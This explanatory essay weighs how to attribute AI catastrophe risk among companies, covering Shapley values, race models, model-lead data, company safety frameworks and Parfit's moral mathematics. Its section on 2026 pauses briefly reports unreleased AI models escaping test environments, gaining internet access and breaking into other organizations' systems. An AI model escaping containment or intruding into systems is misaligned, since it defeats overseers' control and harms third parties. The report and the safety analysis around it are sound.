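Critics of the essay's approach replied that Shapley values may help in sharing out credit or judging a track record, but that someone deciding what to fund should estimate the counterfactual more carefully. One exchange concerned three vaccine programmes, each with an independent 50% chance of success, where one success is enough. The third programme adds only 12.5 percentage points to the chance of getting a vaccine, but its Shapley value is 29.2 points. If the vaccine is worth $8 billion and each programme costs $2 billion, the third adds $1 billion in expected value and isn't worth funding, but its Shapley value of $2.3 billion makes it look like a good investment.

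The critics are right about decisions like this one, where one funder chooses and the others' plans are fixed. But that does not make the marginal figure a fair division of the credit. For that purpose, the Shapley value has the advantage that the shares add up to the total, so nobody's credit is counted twice. A short introduction to the method, *shapley values an introductory example*, describes this as the most important advantage.

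Côté and Steuwer (2022), in *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism*, make another criticism of marginal reasoning, arguing that charity assessments assume that benefits and harms change smoothly with the scale of the work, which is often false. In the case of the three developers, tripling the measured effect of removing one developer would put the industry's risk at under 9%, when it is almost 90%.

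### Fair shares and good incentives

Economists also distinguish who should bear a cost from what will make people behave well. A company has a good incentive only if its bill changes by as much as its choice changes the total harm to everyone. Shares that add up to the total harm may not meet this condition.

In the first example, suppose A can halve its accident risk from 10% to 5%. The total risk would fall by 4.70 points. A's allocated risk would fall by 4.70 points under marginal risk and by 4.85 under the Shapley value, so A would have roughly the right incentive under either rule. Under equal shares, A's allocated risk would fall by only 1.57 points, because B and C would be credited with two-thirds of the reduction.

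The Shapley value works less well when it takes more than one company to cause a harm. Suppose that two companies' products together create an expected loss of $100 million, and that neither product is dangerous alone. Each company's Shapley value is $50 million. If either company could remove the danger for $60 million, neither would, because that is more than the $50 million it would be charged, even though removing the danger would save the public $40 million on balance. Charging each company its marginal risk, which is the full $100 million, would give each a reason to remove the danger, but the charges would add up to twice the expected loss.

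The position reverses if either product alone would cause the whole loss. Each company's marginal risk is then zero, so a marginal charge gives neither a financial reason to withdraw. With a Shapley charge, each would save $50 million by withdrawing. If withdrawing costs each company $30 million, both would withdraw, and the public would avoid a $100 million loss at a cost of $60 million. However, the first company to withdraw saves $50 million without reducing the risk, and the remaining company has to pay the whole $100 million.

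In general, no formula can both give every company a good incentive and make the bills add up to the total expected harm. If A takes a precaution that reduces the expected harm by $1 million, a good incentive requires A's bill to fall by the full $1 million. The bills can then still add up to the total only if nobody else's bill changes. This can be true for every company at once only when the risks simply add up, so that each company's contribution is the same whatever the others do.

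A legislature might therefore give up on measuring shares of the harm. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) suggests allocating liability according to each party's ability to prevent a harm and its resources to remedy it. For the two products, this would put the whole $100 million on whichever company could remove the danger more cheaply. That company would have a reason to spend the $60 million, even though the other had contributed just as much to the danger.

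### How researchers divide climate damage

Researchers who trace climate damage to individual oil, gas and coal producers have faced similar choices. Callahan and Mankin (2025), in *Carbon majors and the scientific case for climate liability*, measured a company's marginal contribution by simulating global temperatures with all historical emissions, then again without that company's. They used the difference to estimate how much hotter extremes became in each region and how much the extra heat had reduced economic growth. They chose this method partly because it resembles the but-for test that courts already use.

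In one study, the emissions of 111 producers caused an estimated $28 trillion in losses from extreme heat between 1991 and 2020, with a 90% range of $12 trillion to $49 trillion. Chevron's part was about $2 trillion. The separate estimates for the five largest producers in the study add up to $9.4 trillion, and removing all five producers' emissions together reduces the losses by about $9 trillion. These losses therefore behave like independent accidents, with little overlap between producers' contributions.

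A proportional rule would give much the same answer, because the losses rise almost linearly with emissions. Each percentage point of the world's emissions since 1850 adds about $834 billion. But each producer's share of the losses depends on when the count begins. A producer with 5% of emissions is responsible for $4.2 trillion if the count starts in 1850, but $2.5 trillion if it starts in 1990, around the time scientists reached a consensus on climate change. A regulator would similarly have to choose whether to count the research an AI company did before anyone recognized the danger.

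Quilcaille, Gudmundsson and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic attribution of heatwaves to the emissions of carbon majors*, studied 213 heatwaves and 180 producers of fossil fuels and cement. The probability of a heatwave does not rise linearly with temperature, so removing one producer's emissions from today's climate changes the probability by a different amount than adding them to a climate without the other producers' emissions. The researchers calculated both changes and averaged them. The averaged contributions added up to roughly the right total for all but one of the heatwaves they tested, and they dropped that one.

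Their average is a shortcut to the Shapley value that uses only the first and last places in the order. An exact calculation for 180 producers would involve 2¹⁸⁰ combinations, a number with 55 digits. The shortcut works well when the contributions nearly add up to the whole risk. For the three accident risks, it gives A 9.70 points, the same as its Shapley value after rounding. But for the three developers, it gives (72 + 2.88) ÷ 2, or 37.44 points each, for a total of about 112 points, which is more than the whole risk.

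Quilcaille and colleagues found that the smallest producer's emissions alone were enough to make 16 heatwaves at least 10,000 times more likely than in the preindustrial climate. For the largest producer, the former Soviet Union, the count was 53 heatwaves. These counts are not shares, because many producers can be counted for the same heatwave. An event that was once nearly impossible needs only a little warming to become thousands of times more likely. Scientific American reported that the uncertainties for individual producers were often high, largely because the most extreme heatwaves are so rare.

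Both studies also depend on a choice about who counts as a party. They assign producers the emissions from burning the fuel they produce, while other studies assign those emissions to the countries or people who burn it. Adding together the results of the two kinds of study would count the same tonne of carbon dioxide twice.

Climate researchers can measure emissions in tonnes and test their models against recorded temperatures. Computing power is just as easy to measure, but nobody has established how the risk of a catastrophe grows with it. Five AI companies form only 32 possible combinations, so a regulator could calculate exact Shapley values in seconds, but it would first have to estimate the risk in worlds where only some of those companies existed.

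## How much would the total risk change if one company stopped?

The marginal risks in the previous examples came from removing one company and leaving the others unchanged, but real companies would react. In the example of five companies that each have an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe over 20 years, the total risk falls from 4.90% to 3.94% if one stops and the other four change nothing. But if the four take over its customers and staff, and each company's risk rises to 1.25% as a result, the total is 4.91%, about the same as before the exit. If they feel less pressure and each company's risk falls to 0.9%, the total falls to 3.55%.

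### How rivals might react

If a company closed, its customers could soon find a replacement. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judge that open-weight models such as GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's revenue of more than $65 billion a year. The customers' spending would then help fund rivals' next models. Many of the closed company's researchers would probably join rivals too, bringing what they know.

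Other reactions would lower the risk. With one fewer company doing the research, dangerous capabilities might arrive later, which would give governments and safety researchers more time. The remaining companies might test their models for longer if they were less afraid of being beaten, and some might follow the example and stop.

But the world would also lose the company's safety research, and a less careful rival might take the lead. Economists and philosophers have modeled some of these effects.

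### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

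A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. If *e* is 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When μ is large, skill decides the race, so a team gains little by cutting corners on safety.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that gives up a small amount of safety, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε ÷ μ, and winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than losing. The sacrifice costs it something only if it would have won anyway, which happens one time in *n* when there are *n* teams. The gain and the cost balance when *s* = μ ÷ (*e* × *n*), so

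risk of disaster = 1 − μ ÷ (*e* × *n*)

or zero if μ is at least *e* × *n*. Adding a team raises the risk because each team is then less likely to win and suffer from its own carelessness, while cutting corners improves its chances as much as before.

The table uses the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues to compare five teams with four when *e* is 1.

| What teams know | μ = 1, five teams | μ = 1, four teams | μ = 4, five teams | μ = 4, four teams |
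|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 80% | 75% | 20% | 0% |
| Only their own | 83% | 80% | 33% | 20% |
| Everyone's | 83% | 80% | 45% | 39% |

One exit lowers the risk in every row, by between 3 and 20 percentage points. In other cases, having fewer teams can raise the risk. If teams know only their own capabilities, *e* is 0.5 and μ is 6, the risk is 0.5% with five teams and 2.1% with two. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

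The table also shows that the race becomes more dangerous as teams learn more about each other. A leader that knows a rival is close behind takes fewer safety precautions to stay ahead. When every team's capability is public, the leader's safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1.

Under that formula, the effect of an exit depends on which company leaves. Suppose *e* is 1, the leader is 0.3 ahead of the second company, and the second is 0.1 ahead of the third. The risk of disaster is then 70%. If the second company stops, the leader's advantage grows to 0.4 and the risk falls to 60%. If the leader stops, the second company leads by only 0.1 and the risk rises to 90%. If the third company stops, the risk stays at 70%.

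AI companies are probably closest to the last row of the table, since anyone can compare their released models. But all the teams in this model would be equally careful in the same position, so it cannot represent a company that is more careful on principle. It also leaves out customers, staff and any benefit from delay.

### A catastrophe that everyone shares

Many people assume that a large enough danger would make rivals slow down. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that it would not if the catastrophe falls equally on everyone. In Tan's model, two rivals are close to deploying a very powerful AI. The first to deploy pays a cost *I*, and with probability π its AI is safe and it wins a prize *V*. If the AI is unsafe, both rivals lose *D*. When the winner takes everything,

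leader's payoff = π × *V* − (1 − π) × *D* − *I*

follower's payoff = −(1 − π) × *D*

The advantage of leading is the difference between the two payoffs, π × *V* − *I*. The loss from the catastrophe is in both payoffs, so it cancels.

For example, let π be 90%, *V* 10, *I* 1 and *D* 100. The leader expects to lose 2 and the follower expects to lose 10. Both would be better off if nobody deployed, but each tries to go first because the leader loses less. If *D* rises to 1,000, the expected losses become 92 and 100, so going first still reduces the loss by 8. Tan calls the range of prizes (*V*) for which rivals deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region". It starts at about 1.1 and extends to about 12.2 when *D* is 100, or 112 when *D* is 1,000.

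The result depends on the assumption that the rival will certainly deploy, with the same chance of disaster, if the company holds back. Suppose there is a 10% chance that nobody else would. Waiting then avoids a tenth of the expected harm. When *D* is 100, that is worth 1, much less than the 8 gained by going first. When *D* is 1,000, it is worth 10, and the company does better to wait. Even a modest chance of preventing the catastrophe therefore brings its size back into the decision. (A payment that only the leader would owe has the same effect.)

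Tan was thinking mainly of the contest between the United States and China, and assumed that the loser would get almost nothing. But companies that lose the lead in AI usually keep many of their customers. If the follower in the example received 40% of the prize, going first would be worth only 0.8.

### Would a rival follow?

In January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would join. He answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed that this would be better, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) starts from this exchange and models when one company's stopping leads another to stop.

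In a model with two firms, each advances its technology until it chooses to stop, and it cannot restart. Each firm earns more as its own technology improves and less as its rival's does. The risk depends only on the more advanced firm and ends once both have stopped. If one firm stops and the other continues at the same speed, the risk therefore doesn't fall. Stopping reduces the risk only if it makes the other firm stop sooner.

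In this model, a firm should continue as long as the next step would raise its future profits by a larger percentage than the step's chance of causing a disaster that ends everything. A step that adds 5% to profits with a 1% chance of disaster is worth taking, but if the rival also stops, a step that adds 2% with a 3% chance is not. If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, both will stop by the point where the risk exceeds the gain, because each knows the other will follow.

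Both firms may race until disaster is certain if each would be slow to learn that the other had stopped, or if each thinks it too likely that the other would never stop. Faster news usually helps, but at intermediate levels of trust it can do harm, because each firm may prefer to wait for the other to stop first.

Armstrong and colleagues found that information about rivals' capabilities made a race more dangerous. In Fudenberg and Koh's analysis, firms instead need to know whether a rival has stopped. A regulator could make stops public without publishing anything about the abilities of unreleased models.

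*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment on how people behave in such races. Pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe development was faster and gave larger immediate rewards, but it accumulated a risk of up to 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Attitudes to risk alone could not explain the unsafe choices; fear of falling behind, the opponent's behaviour and early habits all contributed. But the risk fell only on the participant who took it, so the experiment does not test Tan's result about shared catastrophes.

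### How soon would someone else get there?

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks progress in AI, combines the results of more than 50 tests into an index of capability. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. The 17 other models that led between then and June 2026 stayed on top for a median of about seven weeks, and none did so for more than 98 days.

These figures track models, so a lead ends even when the next leading model comes from the same company. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days, then OpenAI's o1 replaced it and led for another 98, so OpenAI was ahead for at least 194 days in a row. Globaia, a website that presents Epoch's data, counts 12 changes of the lead between companies. Epoch also treats any increase in the score as a new lead, even when the difference is within the margin of error, so some leads would have lasted longer under a stricter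 rule.

The leading companies' best models have similar scores. In Epoch's data for late May 2026, OpenAI's best model scored 159, and the best models from Google, Anthropic and Meta scored between 155 and 157. Meta's score in April was about the same as Anthropic's in February.

Developers of open-weight models are further behind. Epoch AI found that from January to late May 2026, the best open-weight model was on average four months behind the best model of any kind. This counts an open-weight model as having caught up once the older model is no longer significantly better. If the open-weight model must score higher, the lag is six months. Both figures may be too low, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests and companies don't release all their best models. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag in hacking skills at six to seven months.

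The table shows what these figures suggest about the delay that an exit would cause.

| Who stops | Likely delay before the most advanced models reach a given level |
|---|---|
| A company behind the leader | Almost none |
| The leader | About seven weeks, or several months if the next improvement would also have been its own |
| Every company that keeps its model weights private | Four to seven months |

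The delay could be longer than these lags, because they come from a period when the leaders were still operating. Followers can copy a leader's published methods and learn from its products, and would have to do more of the work themselves if the leader stopped. The delay could be shorter if the leader's staff moved to the second-place company.

A delay of this length is worth little unless people use the time well. Suppose the risk is 10% and each extra year of preparation would lower it by 1 percentage point. Seven weeks would then lower it by 0.13 points and four months by 0.33. If the next company in line had a risk of 10.2% instead of 10%, the 0.2-point increase would more than cancel the benefit of the seven weeks.

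Epoch's index also measures only capability, not whether the company that takes over is more or less careful, or how much close competitors had sped up the leader. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* notes that new leading models now arrive sooner and improve less on their predecessors. A seven-week lead may therefore involve only a small difference in capability.

### What happened when companies paused in 2026?

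OpenAI paused the training of its most advanced models twice in 2026. In August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had stopped frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped from its test environment. The same month, Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

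The second pause at OpenAI followed a September incident in which a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI said that training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Before restarting, OpenAI had its own AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and it fixed the flaws they found.

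OpenAI's rivals kept releasing models. Reuters reported that Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and 9to5Google reported that Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September. No competitor appears to have announced a similar stop. Teknisk Ukeblad's *OpenAI stanser trening av de nyeste KI-modellene* reports that the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic had called for a slower pace, and that OpenAI expected to need more pauses.

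This is only weak evidence that rivals would not react if a company really exited. The model that a rival released in September, two days after the pause began, had been in preparation for months, so its release date shows little about how the rival reacted. OpenAI continued to sell its existing models, so its customers had no reason to leave, and its staff expected to go back to work. The overlapping pauses in August also don't show that one company followed the other, because both had recently discovered that their models had broken into other organizations' systems, and each had reason to pause regardless of what the other did.

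The companies are far less open than Fudenberg and Koh's firms would need to be. OpenAI says its September pause began around the 20th, but the public didn't hear of it until the 25th. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, three weeks after it happened. A rival that had stopped in response to the pause would have spent those three weeks waiting for a company that was already training again.

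### Does a careful company lower the total risk?

Some company leaders say that the world is safer with their company at the frontier. Tan cites Amodei's argument that Anthropic has to be at the frontier to "maximize leverage" over the industry's safety standards. On this view, if a careful company left, less careful developers would build the same models a little later, and nobody in a position to do better would have a say in the rules. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that the least cautious developer may determine the outcome. It cites a 2020 survey that found 72 projects in 37 countries working towards human-level AI. Some were run by people who dismissed concerns about safety, and one careful company's exit would not affect those projects.

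Tan's model includes this motive as a "saviour premium", equal to *D* multiplied by the difference between the company's own chance of success and its rival's. If *D* is 1,000 and a company believes its AI has a 90% chance of being safe and its rival's has an 85% chance, going first is worth an extra 50, on top of the 8 it would gain anyway. The companies most worried about catastrophe therefore have the strongest reason to race, as long as they think they are safer than the others. Tan finds similar reasoning in statements by Elon Musk of xAI and Sam Altman of OpenAI, though at most one company can be the safest.

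The opposing view is that every entrant has made the race faster. Tan describes how Musk presented xAI as a correction to what he saw as the failings of OpenAI and Google, so concern about careless developers led another company to join the race. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing makes opponents more likely to race, and that speed leaves less room for caution. They write mainly about countries, but the same could be true of companies. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, adding a fifth team usually increases the risk even when it is as careful as the other four.

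A careful company can lower the total risk by getting ahead of more dangerous rivals and also raise it by adding competition. Suppose the first company to build a sufficiently powerful AI determines the outcome, and the careful company has a one in three chance of being first. The chance of catastrophe is 6% if it is first and 10% if a rival is. Its presence then lowers the total risk from 10% to 8.67%. If the added competition also raised every company's risk by 2 percentage points, the total would be 10.67%, which is higher than if the careful company had stopped. The two effects would cancel out at an increase of 1.33 points, or 0.4 points if the careful company had only a one in ten chance of being first.

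A regulator would therefore need to know how likely the company is to be first, how much safer it is than whoever would replace it, and how much its presence speeds up the others. Epoch's index gives some evidence about the chance of being first. Independent testers could compare safety by trying the same attacks on every company's safeguards and putting every company's agents in the same test networks. Their results would cover only the failures they tested for.

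The effect on rivals is harder to measure. Companies could report how many days they spent testing each model before release. If that time regularly fell after a competitor took the lead, and recovered when the competitor fell back, this would suggest that competition was reducing safety. Analysts would have to allow for other causes of shorter testing, such as faster methods. They would also need to know how much of the company's safety research rivals use, and whether those rivals would have developed the same methods themselves. Each technique that rivals adopt because of the company lowers their risk, so the company could cause more extra competition before its presence did more harm than good.

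## May a company count only the risk it adds?

A company that expects a rival to do the same work if it stops can argue that its work adds little to the total danger. Several companies have included a version of this argument in their *safety frameworks*, the public policies that set out when they will test, restrict or hold back a model. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, an analysis from the research group GovAI, lists six of them: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

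The risk a model adds depends on what it is compared with. A company can use a fixed baseline from the past, such as a world with no AI models or only those of 2023. Anthropic does this for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. It asks whether a well-funded team could use a model in place of a world-leading specialist whom the team would have to recruit if it had, for example, only the best models of 2023. Rivals' releases don't affect that comparison. The dispute is mainly about a moving baseline, where a company compares its model with what rivals offer today and every release by anyone makes the next one look less dangerous.

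### What the companies have promised

Under a rule dating from April 2025, OpenAI may lower its own safety requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has shifted, announce the change to its requirements, and judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Its safeguards must also remain more protective than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the rule when it appeared.

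The rule is part of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. OpenAI was rewriting it by August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), but does not appear to have published a replacement.

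The condition about overall risk is harder to check than it looks, because OpenAI would need to know whether the same attackers can defeat both its safeguards and a rival's, as well as how weak the rival's are. Suppose the rival's safeguards stop 50% of attackers and OpenAI's stop 99%. If every attacker tries both models and the safeguards fail independently, 50.5% of attackers get help from at least one model. If OpenAI then relaxes its safeguards to stop only 60%, the figure rises to 70%. But if everyone who can get past the relaxed safeguards can also get past the rival's, the figure is 50% both before and after the change.

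Anthropic has changed its position more openly. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk below acceptable levels. The commitment did not depend on what other developers did. Anthropic (2026) replaced that policy with version 3.0 in February. PC Gamer reports that Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

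Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, keeps the new structure. One column of a table lists what the company plans to do whatever its rivals do, and the next lists more demanding measures that it recommends to the whole industry but will not promise to follow alone. For example, it recommends that once AI can dramatically speed up AI research, every frontier developer should make a strong argument that even a team backed by a leading state could not cause a catastrophe by using or stealing the developer's models. Anthropic itself promises ambitious security research, thorough records of its AI development and regular reports on its progress.

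The promise to delay now applies only to models that Anthropic calls "highly capable", meaning that they cross its threshold for automated AI research.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
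| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety argument | To match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay until it can |
| A competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

None of these promises requires a delay when a close rival has weak safeguards or safeguards that Anthropic can't assess. A single secretive company makes the second row inapplicable. The first row applies only when Anthropic has a clear lead, which will be rare if rivals usually catch up within weeks or months. Anthropic also says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases.

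These conditions may soon matter. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), Anthropic told investors on 10 November 2026 that it had met the automated research threshold, judging by its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. It did not think its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had crossed the threshold. METR, an outside evaluator, had examined the company's models as of July. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models was low, but said they might plausibly have crossed the threshold already.

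Anthropic uses *marginal risk analysis* to mean an argument that its systems' risks are relatively lower given the risks that other AI systems unavoidably pose. If it relies on this argument while the industry's absolute risk is high, it must publish how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', what benefits come from continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the risk report must be approved by both the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company.

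The company also promises to disclose when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if its marginal contribution is small. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi welcomed the coverage of both absolute and marginal risk in the company's August 2026 report. Readers who reject the marginal argument can therefore still learn how dangerous the company thinks its models are.

Google DeepMind and Meta used related ideas in their 2025 frameworks. Google DeepMind recommended some protections to the whole industry and said that its own adoption might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Meta asked whether a model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a catastrophic plan. Under that test, help that people can already get elsewhere counts for less.

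### The case for counting only the difference

The best argument for counting only marginal risk is that decisions should depend on what they change. Suppose closing a company would cost it $50 billion and lower total risk by 0.1 percentage points, because rivals would take over most of its work. If spending the same $50 billion on safety research for the whole industry would lower total risk by 0.5 points, closing is the worse use of the money, even if the company's absolute risk is 2%.

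If a careful developer stops alone, those with the weakest protections may also be left to set the pace. Anthropic gives this as its main reason for the new policy, though it wrote in July that such a situation had not yet arisen. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI complained that pausing its most capable models had put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it had to make such choices without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards.

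The argument is strongest for information that is already public. If a model refuses to repeat a page of a chemistry textbook, an attacker may only need to go to a library. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues made a similar point about open-weight models in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They asked researchers to compare the danger from such models with what people could already do using other technology, and found that most earlier studies had not done so.

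A textbook will stay in libraries whatever AI companies decide, while a rival's model is available because another company chose to release it. California's SB 53 makes the same distinction in its exclusion for public information. If two companies could each cite the other's model as an existing source, neither would have to count the risk that both had created.

Some companies make the stronger claim that their participation lowers the total risk. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that a careful company can improve the whole industry through a "Race to the Top", because other companies can adopt the safety methods it publishes and have to match its good practices to compete for staff. He says he asks recruits who accept an offer from Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which practice persuaded them, and that those companies then become much more interested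 in it. He concedes that this approach works better for a company in the lead, and that being ahead also speeds up the field.

thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic's example encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety. If even the best company's safety is inadequate, he argues, the combination is a poor bargain.

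### Small steps and other people's recklessness

The online discussion that produced the example of three developers began with an attack on the idea of marginal risk. The writer imagined a laboratory so careless that it had a 1% chance each month of causing a pandemic, and asked whether its work would become acceptable if a second laboratory were just as careless. He thought it obviously would not. He argued that "everyone else is doing it" may excuse some things, but that few people would accept it as an excuse for putting everyone's lives at risk.

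He also objected that a company can make any increase look acceptable by dividing it into smaller steps. Suppose a rule forbids any release that adds more than 0.2 percentage points to the total risk. A company could still add 1 point through ten releases of 0.1 points each, because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. A limit on the increase per year would stop a single company from doing this. But if ten companies each raise the risk by 1% of its current level every month, the total rises by about 10% a month and is 3.3 times as high after a year.

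A commenter replied that nobody really justifies work on advanced AI by saying it adds only a little risk, and that people do it because they believe their contribution improves the odds of a good future. The critic answered that he objected to companies and policymakers adopting marginal risk as a standard, because it makes unacceptable risks seem reasonable. He said he was not attacking individual motives.

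Another reply was that the companies may be in what game theorists call a *stag hunt*. If a single project carries a very high risk of killing everyone, its own leaders have little reason to want it, whatever their rivals do. In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only if both keep their positions, while either can catch a hare alone. Each prefers to wait for the stag as long as the other does, so they need assurance that the other will stay more than they need punishment for leaving. In Tan's model, by contrast, each side still wants to go first even though both would be better off if neither did, so assurance alone would not be enough.

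Which of these describes AI companies depends partly on whether their leaders would stop if everyone else did. thezvi wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if it included all the relevant parties. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable. He gives three reasons: authoritarian states might build the technology first, it will bring great benefits, and he believes companies can build it safely. Only the first reason would no longer apply if everyone stopped.

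### What a group does together

The philosopher Derek Parfit examined such arguments in "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics", a chapter of his book *Reasons and Persons* (1984). One of the mistakes is the *share-of-the-total view*, which holds that when several people produce a result together, each should count an equal part of it as their own doing.

Parfit imagined 100 miners trapped by rising water. Four people standing on a platform weigh enough to lift them out. You could be one of the four, or you could go elsewhere and save ten other people by yourself, in which case a fifth person would take your place. On the share-of-the-total view, you should join the four, because your share would be 25 lives instead of 10. But then only 100 people survive, whereas 110 would survive if you went elsewhere.

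The view can also fail in the other direction. Suppose nobody can take your place, and you could save 50 people elsewhere. Your share of the miners is still 25, so under this view you should leave, and 100 miners die so that you can save 50 other people. Parfit concluded that you should consider how your choice changes the total number of people saved.

So far this favours marginal risk, and is a good reason not to use shares to decide what to do. But Parfit thought it was also a mistake to consider only the effects of each act separately. Suppose X and Y shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him. If only the difference each act made mattered, neither X nor Y would have harmed him, because the other's shot would have killed him anyway.

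Parfit answered that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it harms nobody by itself. He defined the group as the smallest one whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. For the two shots, that group is X and Y. If five companies each release a model that would be enough on its own for the same attack, the group is all five companies.

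He applied the same reasoning to effects too small to notice. In one of his examples, a thousand torturers each press a button that increases the pain of a thousand victims by an imperceptible amount. By the end the victims are in agony, although no torturer has made anyone's pain noticeably worse. The example is close to the objection about small steps, because a rule that tests each step separately would allow every press.

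Philosophers still disagree about whether his principle is necessary. Shelly Kagan argued in "Do I Make a Difference?" (2011) that an ordinary calculation of expected effects can usually explain what is wrong with such acts. Suppose a butcher orders another 25 chickens each time customers have bought 25. Most purchases change nothing, but each has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering an order for 25 more, so its expected effect is one chicken. Kagan's view doesn't require asking what the customers do as a group.

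In "How You Can Help, Without Making a Difference" (2017), Julia Nefsky argued that an act can help to bring about a result without making a difference to it, as long as the result might still fail to happen partly because too few people act that way. A voter can help a candidate win even if the margin turns out to be thousands of votes, but not if the outcome is already certain when they vote.

### Would someone else have done it?

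Suppose five companies are about to build the same dangerous system, and a catastrophe can be avoided only if all five hold back. If one of them thinks there is a 10% chance that the other four will hold back, then by Kagan's method it has a strong reason to do so too. If the catastrophe otherwise has a 5% probability, the company's restraint reduces that probability by 0.5 percentage points. With 8.3 billion lives at stake, that means over 40 million fewer expected deaths. The excuse that someone else would have built the system anyway fails here because that was likely but not certain.

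If at least one rival is certain to go ahead, Kagan's method gives no such reason, and on Nefsky's account the other companies' restraint is also superfluous. Parfit's principle still applies if each company would have gone ahead whatever the others did. The companies would then be in the position of X and Y, and each would belong to the group that caused the catastrophe.

Another of Parfit's examples shows when the excuse may succeed. X has given a man a poison that will soon kill him painfully. Y can save another person's life, but only in a way that kills the poisoned man at once and painlessly. Y does this, but would not have done so if X had not poisoned the man. Parfit thought that Y acts rightly and that X alone harms the man, because the man would have lived if X had acted differently.

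A company that builds dangerous AI only because others are doing so could claim to be like Y. To support the claim, it would have to show that it would stop if they did, and that its participation makes the outcome better, as Y's act does. Anthropic's conditional promises are partial evidence that it would stop, but they cover few situations and Anthropic itself judges whether they apply. It is hard to test whether a company's participation improves the outcome, because that depends on how its rivals would behave without it.

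These arguments concern whether a company acts wrongly, not how much it should pay. A regulator can agree with Parfit that shares should not guide decisions and still use them to divide a bill.

### An absolute limit

The main alternative is an *absolute limit*, a maximum for the risk from a company's own work, whatever its rivals do. A company can't escape it by taking smaller steps or pointing to a less careful competitor. The disadvantage, which led Anthropic to change its policy, is that a limit that binds only careful companies may stop them and leave the others free to continue.

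Nuclear regulators have long used limits of this kind as targets. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's benchmark for accidents that severely damage a reactor's core is 1 in 10,000 per *reactor-year* (one reactor operating for one year). Its benchmark for a large early release of radioactivity is 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year.

The benchmark applies to each reactor, so the total risk can grow as reactors are added, even if every reactor meets the benchmark. The world has about 440 power reactors. If each had exactly a 1 in 10,000 chance of core damage per year, there would be one core damage accident about every 23 years on average. With 1,000 reactors, there would be one every ten years. To keep the total risk unchanged, regulators would have to tighten the benchmark to 0.44 in 10,000.

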